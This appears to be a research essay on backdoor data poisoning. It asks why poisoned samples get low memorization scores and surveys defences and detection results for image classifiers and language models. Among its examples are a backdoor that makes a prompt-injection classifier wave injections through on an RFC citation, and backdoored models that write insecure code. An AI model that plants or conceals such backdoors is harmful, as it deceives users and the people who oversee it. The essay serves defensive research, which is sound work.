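1. If a model memorizes a sample as an exception, the sample has a high memorization score.
2. These poisons have low memorization scores.
3. So the model learned the trigger as a general rule.

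The faulty-measurement argument is:

1. These poisons cause the backdoor.
2. The score does not single them out.
3. So the score measures the wrong thing.

Both conclusions are often true, but neither follows from its premises.

### What a low score leaves open

Suppose an attacker adds 100 identical copies of one unmarked picture of a plane and labels them all "bird". If the defender removes one copy, the model still learns the label from the other 99, so every copy has a memorization score near zero. Yet the model may have learned only that picture's label and still classify other planes correctly. A group of samples can therefore have low scores even though the model has memorized them.

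Clean-label poisons also have low scores whether or not the model learns the trigger, because ordinary birds are enough to predict their label.

The attack success rate is better evidence that the model learned something general, because researchers measure it on inputs that were not in the training data. The copied plane would fail this test. For dirty-label poisons, the average memorization score is about 1 minus the success rate, so the low scores add little evidence beyond the success rate itself.

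Even a high success rate only shows that the backdoor works on new inputs with the same trigger. *Lilith* (2026) criticises earlier attacks on this point, because their reported success is weak evidence of how a model responds to triggers that differ from the one in the training data. Two models could have the same success rate even if one had learned that a grey pixel in a certain place means "bird" and the other that any odd mark does.

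### Correct scores that don't help

According to the faulty-measurement argument, the poisons cause the backdoor as a group, but the score usually measures them one at a time. In an election won by a thousand votes, no single vote changed the result, although the votes together decided it. Similarly, a memorization score near zero can be correct for each of 100 poisons and still not help a defender find them.

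Some scores do mismeasure what they are designed to measure. TracIn, for example, undervalues well-fitted samples because of the low-loss penalty. Renormalization can reduce this error, but it doesn't help when group masking lowers a memorization score, because that score is accurate.

Starting from a different prediction can help. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace a model's abnormal behaviour back to the training data, and needs as few as one test input affected by the attack. Retraining without the samples it identified removed several kinds of poisoning attack, and it outperformed five existing detectors in every scenario tested.

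A measurement can also detect a trigger without identifying what causes the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. For many of these features, however, switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. So a score that finds every poison may still measure a side effect of the backdoor.

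### Removing most of the poisons

The two explanations can both be true, because learning a general rule from many poisons can cause group masking. Group masking can also happen without a general rule, as the copied plane shows. Even when a model learns a general rule, a detector such as SCR can still find the poisons by a deviation they share.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when a defender finds only some of the poisons. They put a small white patch on 1% of the training images, gave them all the same label, and retrained the model without some of them. Removing 80% of the poisons (400 of the 500 in CIFAR-10) did not remove the backdoor. A defender who saw the backdoor remain might wrongly conclude that the 400 removed images had been harmless.

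One other method, selective synaptic dampening, succeeded when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisons. It weakens the weights that matter most for the identified samples. If the model had memorized each poison separately, weakening the weights for a tenth of them probably wouldn't have erased the effect of the rest. This suggests that the poisons shared a mechanism inside the network. But the method also made the model significantly less accurate overall, so general damage may partly explain the result. The method failed completely in a test without a trigger, where Goel and colleagues had swapped half the labels between two classes.

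### Memorizing the trigger instead of the sample

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* that a backdoored text classifier memorizes elements smaller than a training sample. It connects a label with an element that many texts share, such as a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure or a writing style. This is called element-wise memorization, as distinct from sample-wise memorization, in which a model remembers a whole text.

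Their definition covers texts x that do not contain the element e and that the model M does not already give the target label y. The model has β-memorization of the element if, for all such texts,

Pr[M(x ⊕ e) = y] ≥ β,

where x ⊕ e is the text with the element added. This makes β a minimum attack success rate. What Wang and colleagues call memorization is thus close to what the learned-rule argument calls generalization, because the model remembers the element and applies it to new texts. Part of the disagreement about whether models memorize poisons is about the meaning of the word.

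Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the model can do on new triggered texts than on the N poisons it trained on. With probability 1 − δ, the difference in average loss is less than

√((log d + log(1/δ)) / (2N)),

where d is the number of different models that training could produce. The limit falls as N grows, and the researchers conclude that a successful backdoor needs a repeated element. This doesn't follow, because an upper limit on the loss doesn't show that the loss is high when N is small. Peinemann and colleagues' proof that one poison can be enough for some models also counts against it. Besides, for a network with 100 million 32-bit weights, d is so large that the limit is uninformative with fewer than about a billion poisons.

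The experiments are stronger evidence. When Wang and colleagues poisoned a set of 6,920 film reviews, the attack success rate stayed below 50% with 1 to 25 poisons. With a single word as the trigger, the success rate reached 89.5% when about 59 reviews (0.85%) were poisoned.

They then built a defence that looks for repeated elements. It lists every element found in more than 0.5% of the training texts, which narrowed 15,104 words in the film reviews to 368. It adds each listed element to texts that lack it and runs the trained model on them. If the model gives at least 85% of these texts the same label, the defence removes every training text that contains the element.

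Across twelve combinations of datasets and attacks, this defence reduced the average attack success rate from 93.4% to 11.2%, close to the rate for models trained without poisons. Accuracy on clean texts fell by less than one percentage point. Group masking doesn't affect the defence, because it doesn't rely on the effect of removing a single text.

In a dataset of offensive posts, the defence also flagged three offensive words that no attacker had planted, which fits Khaddaj and colleagues' view that triggers are ordinary features. Another weakness is the frequency threshold, which is about 35 texts in the film reviews but 5,000 in a dataset of a million, so the defence would miss rare triggers in large datasets.

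### Recovering memorized poison text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored language models can reproduce their poisons. The researchers gave each model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. For 12 versions of one model, they compared the resulting 6,120 texts with the data used to plant the backdoor. The models reproduced poisons more precisely than clean examples, and the most frequent close matches all contained the trigger.

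The researchers used this to build a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It looks for strings that recur in the reproduced text, then tests which of them change the model's attention patterns and answers in the way a trigger would. It flagged 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and 5 of the 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

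These results can be consistent with low memorization scores because the two measure different things. The scanner depends on whether a model can reproduce the text of its poisons, while the memorization score depends on whether the model must train on a particular poison to predict that poison's label. Repeating the same trigger and response in many poisons probably makes them easier to reproduce and should also make each one less necessary. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not calculate memorization scores, so nobody has shown that the same poisons are both reproducible and low-scoring.

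The scanner may be less useful when there is no fixed text to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorization. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt. For example, one responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to ordinary questions about the books.

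Their own method could still detect that backdoor. They trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models differed. The difference was 204 standard deviations above the benign average for prompts that activated the backdoor, but only 3.7 for similar prompts that did not. A trigger can therefore be an abstract idea and still leave a clear signal in the model's activations.

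### How general is the rule?

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, varied the trigger to find out what a language model had learned. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to a task. The task was to recognise prompt injections, inputs that try to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The trigger, a citation of one RFC (a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards), made the model classify prompt injections as harmless.

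The table shows how often different citations and phrases activated the backdoor. Each column describes a single trained adapter.

| Text added to the prompt | 15 poisons | 20 poisons | 25 poisons | 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
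| Other standards with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 50 poisons, the model had learned a rule broader than the exact trigger but narrower than "any citation of a technical standard". With 20, other RFC citations were only half as effective as the original. Lelle suggests that the model first learns something close to the literal trigger, then shifts to the simpler feature "RFC" as the evidence for it gets stronger.

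Lelle did not measure memorization scores, but judging by the attack success rates, they should fall over the same range. In a larger set of runs, the average success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisons to 94% with 24. If the adapters fitted all their poisons, the average memorization score would fall from about 0.69 to 0.06. The poisons would start to look ordinary at about the point where the rule becomes more general.

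What the model learns also depends on the model and the trigger. When Lelle used the same trigger with a Llama model, the backdoor responded to almost any added text that began with "per", the first word of the original trigger. With a different trigger, made of common English words, the first model learned a combination of several words. Slightly changed versions of the phrase still activated the backdoor, but none of the other kinds of text did.

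Other studies also find that a backdoor can often be activated without the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested with partial triggers, a single piece of a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Another family of models was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the training trigger also produced harmful answers in two backdoored chat models.

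Memorization may even help a backdoor generalize. *GREAT* (2025) suggests that repetition strengthens the memorized link between triggers and labels, which helps the backdoor work with related triggers.

### Other triggers after a repair

A defender who disables one trigger may leave others that work. In Seddik and Seddik's simplified model, a single neuron learns to respond to a direction in the input, and the poisons pull that direction towards the trigger. When the researchers trained all the neuron's weights, the direction's overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. Any other change that moves an input far enough in the learned direction should therefore have a similar effect to the trigger.

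In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in image classifiers. They subtracted the average representation of clean images from that of triggered images to get a "backdoor direction". Moving the representations of clean CIFAR-10 images in this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then searched for small changes to each image that would move its representation in the same direction and make the network choose the target class.

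These alternative triggers still worked after two defences had disabled the original one. On CIFAR-10, a defence called BAN cut the original trigger's success rate to between 9% and 21% (chance is 10%), but the alternatives succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After a second defence, NAD, the original trigger succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 85%.

This is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it seems. Small changes designed for a particular image can also fool unpoisoned networks. In the same study, an ordinary search for such changes, which ignored the backdoor direction, succeeded about 97% to 99% of the time for three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 before any repair. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate doesn't prove that a change uses the backdoor. Their search rewards movement in the backdoor direction, so finding such movement isn't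 independent evidence either. They did not run the same search on clean networks, which would have shown how much of the success was due to poisoning.

### Weak tests

Poisons can also seem ordinary because a study tested too few of them or used a poor threshold. Activation clustering, for example, missed the Blended poisons because the study tested too few of them.

Suppose poisons score 0.2 standard deviations higher than clean samples on average. In a study with 50 poisons, their average score would vary by about 0.14 standard deviations by chance, so the study would usually miss the difference. With 500 poisons, the variation would be about 0.04, and the difference would be obvious. But a randomly chosen poison would score higher than a randomly chosen clean sample only 56% of the time, so the defender still wouldn't have a useful detector.

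Lelle's results show how much a threshold can matter. One detector adds various phrases to prompts and measures how far the effect of the most effective phrase exceeds the average. It found about 80% of the backdoored adapters with a hand-picked threshold of 0.10, and all 30 with a threshold of 0.025, chosen to flag none of the clean adapters.

With only four clean adapters, however, finding no false alarms is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an actual false positive rate of up to about 53%. For Bullwinkel and colleagues' 13 clean models, the limit is about 21%. *ToxScreen* provides roughly 800 backdoored models for testing whether defences can recover a trigger, which allows more precise estimates of how many backdoors they miss.

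### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what a defender or researcher should see under each explanation. More than one can apply to the same poisons.

| Test | The model learned a rule | The score measures the wrong thing | The test was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one of many poisons and retrain | The backdoor barely changes | The score can be low whether or not the backdoor changes | More training runs may reveal a small effect |
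| Remove all the poisons and retrain | The backdoor disappears | The backdoor disappears, although each poison had a low score | No specific prediction |
| Add the trigger to new inputs | The backdoor works | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
| Vary the trigger | Variants that fit the rule work | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
| Use another score on the same poisons | Scores based on removing one poison stay low | A more suitable score finds them | The original score may work with a better threshold or more poisons |

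Removing poisons is not enough to show that the model learned a rule. With the 100 copies of one plane, removing one would also change almost nothing, and removing all of them would end the error. A direct test could compare a dataset containing 100 copies of one mislabeled plane with a dataset containing 100 different planes that share the same mark. The memorization scores should be close to zero in both, but only the marked planes should make the model misclassify new pictures.
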